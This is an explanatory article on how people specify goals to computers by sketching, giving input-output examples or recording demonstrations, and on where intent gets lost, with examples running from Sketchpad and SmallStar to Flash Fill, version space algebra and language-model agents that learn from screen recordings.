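# Specifying goals by sketch and by example, and where intent is lost

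## What does it mean to state a goal by drawing it or by giving examples?

People usually tell a computer what they want in words or in code, but they can also show it by drawing the thing, giving a few examples of an input and the result they want, or doing the job once while software records them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics and program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) have built systems around each of these methods, the earliest in the 1960s. With all of these methods, what the person shows fits more than one goal, so a system can match all of it and still do the wrong thing on the next case.

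*Watch What I Do* (Cypher, Halbert and colleagues, 1993) gathered much of the early research, and Cypher's introduction describes a chore that shows the difficulty. A graphic designer had changed the font in the figures of a large computer reference book. The new font was somewhat larger, so the labels no longer fitted their boxes, and she had to reshape the boxes in more than 120 figures. Suppose she wants a machine to do the job (the measurements below are made up).

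She could say "make the boxes fit their labels", and a colleague would probably manage with that. But the instruction doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, whether two adjacent boxes should stay the same width, or whether an arrow that ended at the old edge should move to the new one.

She could give an input-output example that shows one box before and after her correction. The word "Printer" is 60 points wide in the new font, its old box is also 60 points wide, and her corrected box is 72. The rule might be "make the box 72 points wide", "add 12 points to the old width", "add a fifth to the old width", or "leave 6 points on each side of the word", since all four give 72 here. For a label 135 points wide in an old box of 120, they give 72, 132, 144 and 147, so the first two would cut the label off.

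She could turn on a recorder and drag the right-hand edge of the box until it looks right. The recording then contains the start and end of the drag, along with some details she never meant to teach, such as pulling the right edge rather than the left. It omits her glance at the word to judge where to stop, and any information about the boxes she would have left alone because they already fit.

Or she could sketch a word with a loose box around it. The sketch shows that the box should enclose the whole word with some space around it, which the pair of measurements left unclear. But the gap is wider on the right because her hand slipped, and the corners are round because she drew fast. Someone looking only at the sketch can't tell which features she intended.

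### The terms

The designer's intent is what she wants done, including on boxes she has not looked at yet. A specification is whatever a person hands over to convey an intent, so the sentence, the pair of boxes, the recording and the drawing are all specifications. Programming by example infers a program from pairs of inputs and wanted outputs, while programming by demonstration infers a procedure from a recording of someone carrying it out. Older writing often treats the two as the same. In the glossary of the 1993 book, Myers, Smith and colleagues list them as synonyms and use the words "input-output" and "trace-based" to mark the difference.

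The version space is the set of all rules that the system's language can express and that fit everything the designer has supplied so far. If the language has no term for the width of a word, the version space cannot include "leave 6 points on each side", however many boxes she corrects.

Since the candidates fit the evidence equally well, the system needs a prior, a built-in or learned preference, to choose among them. (The 1993 glossary calls this "bias.") Myers and colleagues point out that neither always choosing the narrowest candidate nor always choosing the broadest works alone, so these rules can't replace a prior. The narrowest is just the list of examples already seen, and the broadest covers everything that no counterexample excludes.

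A specification is underspecified where it leaves open something the person cares about, like the margin in the spoken request. It is overspecified where it fixes something she does not care about, like the choice of edge in the recording. Most specifications are both. An incidental feature is a property of the specification that she did not mean, like the lopsided gap in the sketch. A wrong generalization occurs when a system's behaviour fits the specification but departs from the intent on a new case. For example, "Add 12" works for "Printer" but cuts off the end of the longer label.

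### Where intent is lost

Between the designer's wish and the finished figure, intent can go missing in five places.

1. The person's idea is unfinished. The designer may not know whether neighbouring boxes should match until she sees two that don't. Drawings are especially prone to this, because people draw in order to find out what they want. A sketch "is not a contract", write Johnson, Gross and colleagues (2008), in *Computational Support for Sketching in Design*; it is a proposal that its maker can change, erase or build on. Better inference does not help here, since there is no decision yet to infer.

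2. The specification omits or adds something. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, give the case of a person demonstrating how to make text bold and italic on a word that happens to be bold already. The person applies only the italics, and the recording lacks half the procedure. People also add things, for instance by selecting the wrong object before the right one.

3. The system misreads a mark or an action. GRAIL, a flowchart editor that the RAND Corporation built in the 1960s, treated a scrawl across a connecting line as a command to delete the line. In another drawing the same scrawl might be shading. Clicks have the same problem. *Work2Skill*, a research system that turns screen recordings into written instructions for AI agents, starts from the observation that a click's coordinates show where it landed and not what the control there means; *Work2Skill* (2026)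 therefore also records the names of on-screen controls where the software supplies them.

4. The system reads everything correctly but extends the rule wrongly. Cypher and colleagues work through a drawing of an arch in which the user has just added the second pillar, 40 pixels wide and 120 high. They list six valid descriptions of that width, among them "40 pixels", "1/3 of its height" and the width of the first pillar. They then set out some plausible rules of thumb for choosing, one of which prefers relationships within an object to relationships between objects, and these select "1/3 of its height". Yet somebody building an arch surely wants the pillars to match. Make the second pillar 150 high and the chosen rule widens it to 50, while the first stays at 40.

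5. Nobody checks the result. Peridot, a system of the 1980s for building menus and scroll bars by demonstration, asked the user to confirm every rule it inferred. Myers and McDaniel, in *Demonstrational Interfaces*, report that people tended to answer yes to every question, apparently on the assumption that the computer knew what it was doing. Automatic checks do not fill the gap. Those in *Work2Skill* confirm that the written instructions have the required structure, which is no evidence that they are correct.

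The third and fourth places are easy to confuse, but they differ in how easily a user can catch the error. Cypher imagines a user who selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in a mail message. The user might mean the subject of this message, the first four words of the subject, any subject that begins with "Re:", or all subjects to do with next week's meeting. If the system took the selection to be a different line, the user could see the mistake on the screen immediately. If it identifies the right words but misinterprets why the user selected them, the error appears only in another message, because all four interpretations pick out the same words in this one.

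Myers and McDaniel test whether a system infers anything by asking whether it can act wrongly even when the user has made no mistake. A system that never infers goes wrong only through the user's errors or a bug, but the user has to make every decision about what the example stands for.

### From Sketchpad to screen recordings

The first well-known drawing system inferred almost nothing about what the user meant. Sutherland (1963), in *Sketchpad*, described a program that let an engineer draw on a computer display with a light pen. To make a regular hexagon, the user drew any closed six-sided figure and a circle, moved each corner onto the circle, then pointed at the sides and pressed a button to declare them equal. The computer adjusted the figure until every condition held. Because the user specified these relations with buttons, the drawing could be rough, and the program did not have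 to infer whether a nearly regular hexagon was meant to be regular. Sketchpad kept the relations when the user later moved a part.

Smith (1975), in *Pygmalion*, applied the same idea to programming. The user defined a function by working through one concrete case on the screen, as if on a blackboard, while the system recorded each step. Looking back in the 1993 collection, Smith uses the factorial function as an example, starting from the number 6. The user can see that 6 is not 1 but has to insert a test for 1 anyway, because a later input might be 1. The user works on one example but must still think like a programmer about all the cases it does not cover. Smith also calls Pygmalion a toy. On its 64-kilobyte machine, it could compute the factorial of 3 but ran out of memory on 4.

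By the time of *Watch What I Do*, ordinary office software had macro recorders, which replay keystrokes and mouse movements exactly. Cypher gives an example of how this fails. A user records dragging a document called "May Advertisement" onto a backup disk, but on replay the icons have moved, and the same drag drops "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder. Programming by demonstration was supposed to fix this by working out the purpose of the drag, and the eighteen systems in the book approach the problem in different ways. SmallStar had the user pick a description of each object from a fixed list, while Eager looked for a pattern across several repetitions of a task. Neither approach had prevailed. Cypher and colleagues concede that systems which inferred had a reputation for being unreliable, while those which did not could burden the user with the work of programming. In the book's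 foreword, Alan Kay went further and wrote that programming by example did not yet exist in any meaningful sense.

It reached a mass audience two decades later in a narrow form, when Microsoft Excel 2013 introduced Flash Fill, which completes a column of text from one or two examples. Roboticists have since trained robots to take a hand-drawn sketch of the finished scene as their goal. In 2026 the macro recorder returned, this time using a language model. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* and a similar feature from Anthropic both turn one recording of a person at work into reusable written instructions for an agent. *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's feature in July. As Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains, the user can read the instructions before deciding whether to save them, whereas Peridot's users had no such text to read.

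### Why people show instead of telling

Sutherland thought typed statements were a cumbersome way to describe the shape of a machine part or the wiring of a circuit, and he compared typing at a computer to writing letters to it instead of conferring with it. Typing still seems cumbersome for describing anything spatial. Sketching also helps people think, a use that has little to do with computers. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey of interaction designers and related practitioners in which 97% began their projects by sketching.

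The original argument for specifying procedures by example was mostly about programming languages. Cypher argued that someone who knows how to do a task on a computer should not need to learn a language such as C to automate it. Even the easier languages were strict about wording. In HyperCard, an Apple program with an English-like scripting language, "Hide the message box" worked but "Close the message box" produced an error. This part of the argument is much weaker now that people can type an ordinary sentence to a language model.

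Smith's other reason has held up better. Someone writing general instructions has to imagine the state of the machine, but can see what is happening when working on a real value. In 1978, Gael Curry built a system much like Pygmalion, except that the user manipulated abstract symbols such as "n" instead of actual numbers. Curry reported making the kind of mistake at the edges of a range that Smith had hoped to prevent, because the actual values weren't visible. This is one programmer's experience, not an experiment, but most people who have written a spreadsheet formula for a whole column before trying it on one row will recognize the problem.

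For the newest systems, the main reason to demonstrate a task rather than describe it is that people leave out what they know too well to mention. *Work2Skill* points out that an agent given the clear request "Submit my reimbursement" still has to find the right company portal, pick the receipts and know what needs checking before the form goes in. An employee who does the job on screen supplies at least some of this without having to think about it. OpenAI accordingly recommends recording for work that is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or is "easier to show than to describe".

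OpenAI and Anthropic still encourage users to explain their recordings in words. OpenAI asks users to state their goal and which inputs may vary before recording, and to add any hidden preferences afterwards. Anthropic suggests talking throughout the recording, because the screen alone cannot show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options.

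## Why do several rules always fit the same examples?

Suppose someone has a column of names and wants the initials in the next column. She types "AL" beside "Ada Lovelace" and leaves the rest to the software. At least four rules fit this example. The software could take the first letter of each word, all the capitals, the first letters of the first and last words, or characters 1 and 5 (counting the space). These rules can give different results for other names.

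| Name | First letter of each word | All capitals | First letters of first and last words | Characters 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | AL | AL | AL | AL |
| Max Planck | MP | MP | MP | MP |
| Alan Turing | AT | AT | AT | A and a space |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | LvB | LB | LB | Li |
| Johann Sebastian Bach | JSB | JSB | JB | Jn |

Nobody would want "Li" for Ludwig van Beethoven, but a music cataloguer might well want "LvB", and someone labelling luggage might want "LB". The Ada Lovelace example doesn't help choose between "LvB" and "LB", because her name has only two words and both start with a capital.

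A second example may not help. "Max Planck" gives "MP" under all four rules, because Max has as many letters as Ada. "Alan Turing" eliminates only the rule that counts characters. Separating the first rule from the second takes a name like Beethoven's, and separating the second from the third takes one like Bach's. An input on which two candidate rules give different results is called a distinguishing input. But someone who doesn't know which rules the software is choosing between has no particular reason to try Beethoven next.

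### The general argument

There are far more than four candidates. If we change a fitting rule's answer for one name the person hasn't shown, as in "all capitals, except that Marie Curie becomes XX", the new rule fits the examples equally well. The possible names and answers are unlimited, so the rules are too. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the same fact about programs, that infinitely many of them fit any finite set of examples but disagree on inputs nobody has shown yet.

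Without a preference among rules, examples do not make any answer likelier for the cases they leave out. Suppose the task is to mark each of ten messages as urgent or not. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to do this, and each is a possible rule. Three examples leave 2^7 = 128 of them. For any one of the other seven messages, 64 of the remaining rules mark it urgent and 64 do not. Each further example halves the number of remaining rules, but they still split evenly on every unmarked message. Only when the person has marked all ten messages is there a single rule left, and by then there is no work left to automate.

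The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a word, "grue", that applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

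Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone brought up on "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". He proposed favouring "green" because it is, in his term, entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in a great many past predictions and on "grue" in none. This lets people choose between the two, but the preference comes from their past habits rather than from the emeralds.

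Goodman's second example is closer to the column of initials. A tailor's swatch is a sample of the cloth's colour and weave, but not of its size. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) he imagines a customer who orders upholstery material exactly like the sample and receives several hundred little pieces with zigzag edges. The shop has matched every property of the swatch, including its size and edges. Tailors and their customers know by custom which properties count. "AL" could equally be a sample of initials, capitals or two-letter codes, and software has no custom for choosing between them unless its builders supply one.

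Nobody needs to eliminate every wrong rule. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes an exchange on an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract numbers like 865-000-0000 from longer lines of text. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, but the user soon found a line with no bracket. The second program found the first hyphen and took it along with the three characters before it and the eight after. On a line containing "GEDA-MARY 100MG", that returns "EDA-MARY 100". The third program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, another hyphen and four more characters, and the user was satisfied.

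Gulwani then asks why the expert didn't offer a fourth program that required digits, or a fifth that required 865 at the start. These rules differ, but they may all give the same results on every line in that user's spreadsheet. Ambiguity does harm only when the candidate rules disagree on a case that actually comes up. For a one-off job, the user can check for such cases because all the inputs are already in the column, but she can't do so for next month's names if she keeps the rule and reuses it.

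### Storing a trillion candidates

Software that compares the candidates must first store them, and there are too many to list one by one. Lau, Domingos and Weld (2000), in *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, solved this by storing the parts of programs instead of whole programs. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had earlier used version spaces for rules that output only yes or no, and the new method extended them to rules with any kind of output. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, developed the method further for a text editor that learned repetitive edits.

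The initials show how it works. The software starts with two small sets. The first contains ways of getting "A" from "Ada Lovelace":

- the fixed letter "A"
- character 1
- the first capital
- the first letter of the first word

The second contains ways of getting "L":

- the fixed letter "L"
- character 5
- the second capital
- the last capital
- the first letter of the second word
- the first letter of the last word

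Any entry from the first set followed by any entry from the second is a program that outputs "AL". The software therefore stores only 4 + 6 = 10 entries to represent 4 × 6 = 24 programs. Lau and colleagues call this combination a join. The join is independent if a pair fits the examples whenever each of its halves does. The software can then represent the product of the set sizes while storing only their sum. For example, three sets of 10,000 options each take 30,000 entries and represent 10^12 programs.

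Two of the original four candidates, "first letter of each word" and "all capitals", don't have this two-part form because they process names of any length. A second operation, union, adds them to the set of pairs. The storage needed is again the sum of the parts, so twelve entries now represent 26 programs.

When another example arrives, the software checks each entry separately and drops those that fail. "Alan Turing" with "AT" removes the fixed letter "L" and character 5, but not the fixed letter "A", because both first names begin with "A". Lau and colleagues describe the same problem with a list of papers all by one author, from which a system may learn that every author has that name. Adding "Ludwig van Beethoven" with "LB" removes the fixed "A", the first letter of the second word, and the loop that takes the first letter of each word. Each set still has three entries, and the all-capitals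 loop also remains, so 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 programs still fit.

The software can use these ten candidates without choosing one, by running them all on the next name and collecting the results. For "Johann Sebastian Bach", six give "JB", three give "JS" and one gives "JSB". In the 2000 version, each candidate gets one vote, so the software picks "JB". But "JB" wins only because this language has two ways of describing the B (the last capital, and the first letter of the last word), so the count reflects the designer's vocabulary more than anything the user did. The 2001 version therefore lets the designer give the candidates different probabilities, and the software adds up the probabilities for each output. In a web page, for instance, a user is probably less likely to want to move the cursor "634 characters forward" than to just after the next table tag.

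The compact storage works less well when parts of a program depend on each other, as when a "paste" makes sense only after a "cut". The designer must then either store the allowed combinations one by one, which takes much more space, or treat the parts as independent and include some impossible programs.

How many examples would it take to make the choice safe? Lau and colleagues apply a standard result from learning theory. Let |H| be the number of programs the language can express, and suppose the examples are random draws from the same source as the future cases. To be 1 − δ sure that every surviving candidate errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to have m examples, where

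m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

With 10^12 programs and both ε and δ set at 5%, this comes to 613 examples. With 10^30 programs it comes to about 1,440, only a little over twice as many for a vastly larger language. But in the same researchers' user study, people did not want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. With only two examples, the guarantee no longer holds, and the system's preferences largely determine the outcome.

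Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, mention that on the order of 10^30 programs can fit a user's examples in a spreadsheet system. They note that a typical interface runs only the top-ranked one.

### How a system picks one

The crudest method is to leave most rules out of the language. The system then can't produce "all capitals, except that Marie Curie becomes XX", because it can't express an exception for one person. This lets it learn quickly, but it fails badly when the intended rule has been left out. Lau and Weld (1999), in *Programming by Demonstration*, built a system that generalized from as few as two rounds of a task, using a language with no "if". They gave it a trace in which a user copied the subjects of Dan's emails into one file and everyone else's into another. The closest rule it could express was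 to save every message to all the files. Their second system had a richer language and learned the right rule, but needed four rounds.

*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes the engine behind Excel's Flash Fill, which combines a restricted language with a ranking. Programs in this language can print fixed text, copy part of the input, repeat a step, choose between cases and join the results. To copy part of the input, a program can locate each end of that part by counting characters or by matching the text on either side ("just after the first hyphen").

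Given one example, the engine considers every way of cutting the output into pieces. The twelve-character phone number "425-706-7709" can be cut in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, but the pieces all come from just 78 stretches of neighbouring characters. The engine draws a graph with a point at each gap between characters, including the two ends, and a line for each stretch, labelled with all the expressions that would produce it. Any path from the start of the output to its end is then a program that fits the example. This is version space algebra again, with each part stored once and shared among a huge number of programs.

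For a second example, the engine builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. If no program appears in both, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that separates them. In one of the paper's tasks, phone numbers arrive in several formats and some lack an area code. The resulting program counts the groups of digits. If there are three, it puts hyphens between them, and if there are fewer, it adds "425" at the front.

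Finally, the engine ranks the remaining programs. Gulwani and colleagues rank smaller and simpler programs higher, following Occam's razor. They can also rank a program lower if it fails on the column's unfinished rows or if its results there look unlike the examples.

One of their demonstrations is almost the initials problem. From "Association of Computing Machinery" and "ACM", the tool learns to take all the capitals, and it then abbreviates other names correctly. The user was lucky in her example, because the lowercase "of" ruled out taking the first letter of each word, which would give "AoCM". "Ada Lovelace" has no lowercase word, so both rules would fit it. "All capitals" is a short program partly because the language has a built-in term for capital letters and none for the first letter of a word. This is a practical case of Goodman's point about "grue", that which rule counts as simplest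 depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

Flash Fill got good reviews in the general press, but John Walkenbach, who wrote well-known Excel textbooks, was more wary. Mayer and colleagues quote him calling the feature controversial and warning that it could produce a lot of bad data. He expected most of the results to be fine, but thought that a user who didn't check them closely could miss the occasional wrong one. That seems right, because the engine only ranks programs that fit every example. Any mistakes are therefore in the rows the user didn't fill in herself, where a wrong "LB" looks as tidy as a right one.

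### What language models added

A language model that writes code doesn't need a special-purpose language. It can propose programs in Python, and its training makes some programs more likely than others. Li and Ellis (2024) tested this approach in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* and found that untuned models of the time did poorly. They then took an existing model trained on source code and trained it further on made-up programs with their inputs and outputs. For each problem, they had it write tens or hundreds of programs, discarded those that contradicted the examples, and chose one of the rest at random.

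On a set of text-editing problems, Flash Fill got every held-out case right for 33% of the problems, and the tuned model for 82%. The model had written at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, so in 6% it had a correct program but the system chose another that fit the examples just as well. Better search can't fix these failures, because the search has already found a correct program. FlashFill++, a later Microsoft system, found at least one correct program nearly 100% of the time, but no figure was published for how often it also chose the right one.

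The tuned model could also make changes that the old languages could not, such as turning "NY" into "New York", because its training text covered American states. But the rules it produced still reflected the problems it was tuned on. A smaller version scored 76% on one collection of text problems after training on other problems from that collection, but 59% when Li and Ellis trained it on a different, mostly easier collection.

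The older systems had the same weakness, but worse. Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, compared two of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on tasks that rearrange tables. They measured the average share of correct cells, so their scores aren't comparable with Li and Ellis's.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prose (search, from Microsoft) | 0.473 |
| Foofah (search, from university researchers) | 0.571 |
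| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.797 |
| Foofah first, then GPT-4o if it fails | 0.863 |

Prose scored 0.949 on problems from its own developers and no more than 0.286 on any of the other four sets. Foofah scored 0.300 on Prose's problems. Each designer had built a language around the tasks they expected, and it worked well on those tasks.

GPT-4o made a different sort of mistake. In one task, the example table listed an item's payments on four rows, numbered 1 to 4, and the wanted output put the four amounts side by side on one row. The model's program used the row numbers as positions in the output, which fit the example perfectly. But the consecutive numbering was incidental, like Ada's first name having three letters. The test table's rows were numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the program crashed, which is at least easy to notice.

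Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a current one would probably handle this table. It would do so by better guessing what people usually mean by such tables, since the example still fits both readings.

### Would a good enough prior settle the matter?

Many people see the four candidates as an academic problem, since everybody knows roughly what initials are and a system trained on most of the internet has that information too. For most requests that is a fair reply, and it is why Flash Fill works at all on a single example.

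Examples that fit two rules don't change the odds between them. In the usual Bayesian calculation, the system keeps the prior weight of each rule that fits the examples, sets the others to zero, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose it starts by giving "all capitals" nine times the weight of "first letter of each word". "Ada Lovelace" fits both, so the odds stay at nine to one, even after a thousand more names like Max Planck and Alan Turing. Someone who wants "LvB" for Ludwig van Beethoven needs an example that includes a lowercase word, and a single one is enough to rule out "all capitals".

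Chan and Cotterell prove a general version of this. Their system groups programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs, asks the user for further outputs, and stops when one group has more than half the total weight. It ends on a wrong group exactly when some group started with more weight than the right one and fits every answer the user gave.

Suppose the prior is perfect, meaning that it matches how often people want each result. Of every hundred people who type "AL" beside "Ada Lovelace", say that ninety want "LB" for Ludwig van Beethoven and ten want "LvB" (these numbers are made up). The best single guess is "LB", which is right 90% of the time. But the same ten people get a wrong result every time they ask, because their records follow a less common convention. Perhaps half of their names are Dutch. Improving the prior can't help them, since it is already correct.

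A system guesses better when it relies on the user's own habits instead of the average person's. Lau and colleagues suggest adjusting the probabilities over time to favor the kinds of rules a user prefers. Li and Ellis trained their model on problems from the new source, without the solutions, and it then solved around ten percentage points more of them. A system could also read the column heading. These methods narrow the gap, but a user who has wanted "LB" all year and wants "LvB" today is worse off than a new user, because the system has learned to expect "LB".

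A prior can still be useful when it doesn't settle which rule is right. If a system puts the odds at nine to one, it can flag Beethoven's row as uncertain and ask about it before filling it in. This works only if the odds are about right. Chan and Cotterell checked this for six open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, on a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions. For every model, the group of programs with the most weight was correct far less often than its weight implied, which means the models became overconfident too early. Some of that may be due to the benchmark, since its functions are not necessarily ones people would find natural, and all six models are small by the standards of 2026. Still, the best of them started with ten examples, could ask for up to twenty more, and ended with the right function 41.5% of the time.

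## What does a demonstration leave unsaid about the task?

A recording of someone at work includes every step between the input and the output. It rules out many procedures that would fit the input and output alone, because a procedure has to match the steps too. But it often doesn't show why the person took those steps. Suppose the woman with the column of names turns on a recorder before she types "AL" beside "Ada Lovelace". She chooses the letters by eye, so the recording will show only that she pressed A and then L. She would press the same keys whether she was picking out the capitals or the first letter of each word.

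Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, thought the choice of which data to use caused the most trouble in recorded programs. The user makes that choice mentally, so the system never receives that part of the procedure.

### Which object did the person mean?

*SmallStar* describes the system Halbert built to deal with this. The system imitated the Xerox Star, an early office computer that showed documents, folders and printers as icons. The user pressed "Start Recording" and did the task, and SmallStar wrote out the steps in something close to English.

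In one of Halbert's examples, a user wants to delete the BASIC programs from a list of three files: A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS. With typed commands, the user would enter an instruction to delete everything ending in .BAS, which states the rule. With a mouse, the user selects A.BAS and A1.BAS and deletes them. The intended rule could be "files ending in .BAS", "files that start with A and end in .BAS" or "files that start with A". If BUDGET.BAS and ACCOUNTS.TXT turn up next month, the first rule deletes the budget program, the second deletes neither file, and the third deletes the accounts.

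Halbert's name for the missing rule is a data description. *Programming by Example* gives four reasons why someone might use a particular object:

- It is fixed, and the program should use it every time.
- It came out of an earlier step.
- It stands for something the user will supply on each run.
- It has some property, or some relation to other data, that made the user pick it.

SmallStar kept a description for every object in a recording and let the user change it on a form. Suppose a user records moving a document called "Treaty" out of a folder called "Negotiations". If the user chooses NAME on the form, SmallStar will look for a document called "Treaty" next time. POSITION makes it take the first or last document in the folder, whatever its title. PROMPT makes it stop and ask the user, and ANY lets it take any document in the folder.

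The folder needs a description as well, since the user might want this particular folder or whichever one is open. When someone deletes a few words from a table, SmallStar creates descriptions for the words, the field, the row, the column, the table and the document. If each of the six had only two plausible readings, the deletion would have 2^6 = 64 readings.

A demonstration also doesn't show whether two uses of the same object are connected. SmallStar assumed they were, and Halbert reports that this was rarely wrong. But *Programming by Example* describes an exception in which a user who wants to print two documents on two printers sends both to the same one because the other is broken that day. The recording looks exactly like that of someone who always wants a single printer. SmallStar had a menu command for separating the two uses afterwards.

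Halbert chose not to have SmallStar guess any of this. It described every icon by name, and the user corrected the description on a form where necessary. An earlier version asked for the description during the recording, which was distracting. In an informal trial, five people could usually record a task, sometimes with a little coaching. The form offered only a fixed list of options, so someone who wanted "the longest document in the folder" would have needed a programming language, which demonstration was meant to make unnecessary.

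The problem persisted after the Star. In *Scripting Graphical Applications by Demonstration*, Myers (1998) observed that people had tried many times to add macros to graphical programs and had never succeeded, and blamed this mainly on the data description problem.

### Values, loops and conditions

A value recorded in a demonstration may be part of the procedure or just what was needed that day. *Programming by Example* describes a calculator that compared several examples to distinguish the two. If the user entered 2 + 3 ÷ 4 and later 2 + 3 ÷ 7, it treated the last number as a variable and prompted for it on the next run. This method only detects numbers that have already changed. If the 3 were this month's exchange rate, the calculator would keep using it until the user entered a different one.

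A single recording doesn't show which values change from one use to the next, because there is no other recording to compare it with. Someone who records an expense claim, for example, types a date, an amount, a department code and a manager's name. Most people would guess that the date and the amount vary and that the code doesn't. The manager's name is harder to classify, because it can stay the same for two years and then change.

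Loops are ambiguous in a different way, because the recording has to stop somewhere. The system in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of ordinary computer work into structured procedures. It infers a "for each" loop when at least two stretches of activity follow the same pattern and differ mainly in the thing acted on, as when someone sets up and checks accounts for two users. It infers a "while" loop when the person repeats something until a condition holds, as when someone edits a website and rebuilds it until a test passes.

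These are sensible rules for recognizing repetition, but they don't determine when it should stop. A person who sets up two accounts and stops may have reached the end of the list, run out of licences or taken a break. If the person demonstrates only one item, the recording contains no repetition. SmallStar had the user add the loop. The user recorded moving one document, changed its description to ANY, and then wrapped the step in a "Repeat" command that covered every document in the folder.

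A demonstrator can also stop on purpose. *Work2Skill* has a recorded task about a half-finished tax return, and the written instruction for it includes "Don't submit it yet". Without those words, a recording that ends just before the "Submit" button could equally come from someone who forgot to press it.

Conditions are harder still, because people check them silently. In Halbert's example, a mail room sends parcels under a pound first class and all others fourth class. The user looks at the form, sees a light parcel, changes "Fourth" to "First" and prints the form. The recording contains the change and the printing, but not the glance at the weight, so running it on a five-pound parcel sends that first class too. In SmallStar, users who realized that they had made a decision could fix this by selecting the steps that depended on the weight, wrapping them in an "if", and then pointing to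 the weight field and entering the limit.

Some other early systems handled exceptions only when they came up. According to Cypher and colleagues, Tinker detected when a new demonstration departed from the old one and prompted the user for a test to distinguish the two situations. Metamouse, a drawing assistant, prompted the user for help when it couldn't carry out an action it had predicted, for instance because there was no box of the right size. Neither method would help much in the mail room, because nobody has demonstrated a heavy parcel yet and nothing goes wrong on the screen when the program changes one to first class.

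Forty years later, Jiang and colleagues leave branches out of their procedures. They point out that a recording shows only the path the person took, so the choice between that path and the alternatives usually stays hidden.

The absence of something is particularly hard to demonstrate. Cypher and colleagues mention a user who picks an object because it is not red. However many blue and green objects the user selects, the recording doesn't show that the rule is "not red". One early system, Turvy, let users state such conditions in ordinary language during the demonstration.

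### Slips, interruptions and order

All of this assumes that the person performed the task properly. Cypher and colleagues borrow the term "felicity conditions" from research on teaching for what a student can normally count on in a lesson. The teacher shows every step, is consistent, makes no mistakes and adds nothing irrelevant. People recording their work break all four conditions, but most systems from the early 1990s needed a perfect demonstration.

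Software can now clean up much of this. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a raw log of mouse and keyboard events. It joins keystrokes into typed text, applies each Backspace so that only the final text remains, and removes the extra single click that precedes a double click. These steps remove fumbling, but if someone opens a spreadsheet and closes it ten seconds later, the clean log doesn't show whether they opened the wrong file or needed to check a figure in it.

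Interruptions by other work may be easier to separate out. Jiang and colleagues cut recordings of separate work sessions into two to four pieces each and shuffled together the pieces of up to fifteen sessions. Their system sorted the activities back into tasks with an agreement of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Its task count was off by about half a task on average. This is a strong result, but separate sessions presumably differ in their files and subject matter. A short detour within one task, such as looking up a price in an old email, shares both with the work around it.

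Every recording also puts the steps in some order, whether or not the order matters. Cypher and colleagues note that people vary the order between demonstrations when it doesn't affect the result. A system with several demonstrations could learn from this which steps are interchangeable, though it first has to recognize that the demonstrations show the same task. With only one demonstration, it can't tell whether the order is required or just the person's habit.

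In one case in *Work2Skill*, the order of the steps mattered. The task was to book a restaurant table for ten, dealing with three fallback restaurants before confirming. GPT-5.5 followed instructions that three different methods had derived from the same recording. With the instructions from two earlier methods, one of them ShowUI-Aloha, it made the main booking but didn't finish the work on the fallbacks, and scored 55 out of 100. The Work2Skill instructions were to deal with the fallbacks before confirming, and to recheck fields that might have reset in the meantime. With these, it scored 100. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the order gets lost.

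### Three systems and their users

By 2008, programming by demonstration (PBD) had produced many research papers but no widely used product. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looked for the reasons in three systems she had helped develop. The paper draws on user studies and informal comments and gives no counts, so it can't show how common each complaint was. But the complaints are specific, and several concern what happens after the system misinterprets a demonstration.

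SMARTedit, the text editor from the previous section that learned repetitive edits using version space algebra, had no tolerance for mistakes. Suppose the woman with the column of names gives "AL" for Ada Lovelace and then means to type "AT" for Alan Turing, but hits the Y next to the T. None of the 26 programs in the previous section's small language outputs "AY" for Alan Turing, so the version space is empty. When this happened, SMARTedit made no predictions, and the user had to start again with a new macro. The same thing happened if the user made no mistake but wanted something that the language couldn't express. A user who didn't know how the algorithm worked couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistake or a limit of the language.

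SMARTedit's users also complained that they couldn't edit its rules directly and had to give more examples instead. Its descriptions of those rules were hard to read, such as "Set the CharWeight to 1" for "make the text bold". Users would have preferred a summary like "delete all hyperlinks" to a series of small editing commands.

Sheepdog learned system administration tasks from recordings of several experts, such as how to repair a Windows laptop's network settings whatever state they were in. It stored what it learned as a statistical model that predicted the next action from the contents of the screen. The only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. Administrators disliked the idea of sending a client something that might wipe the hard disk. Lau argues that even 99% accuracy isn't enough if the remaining 1% could be destructive. Early versions of Sheepdog also failed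 if an instant message popped up while they were running.

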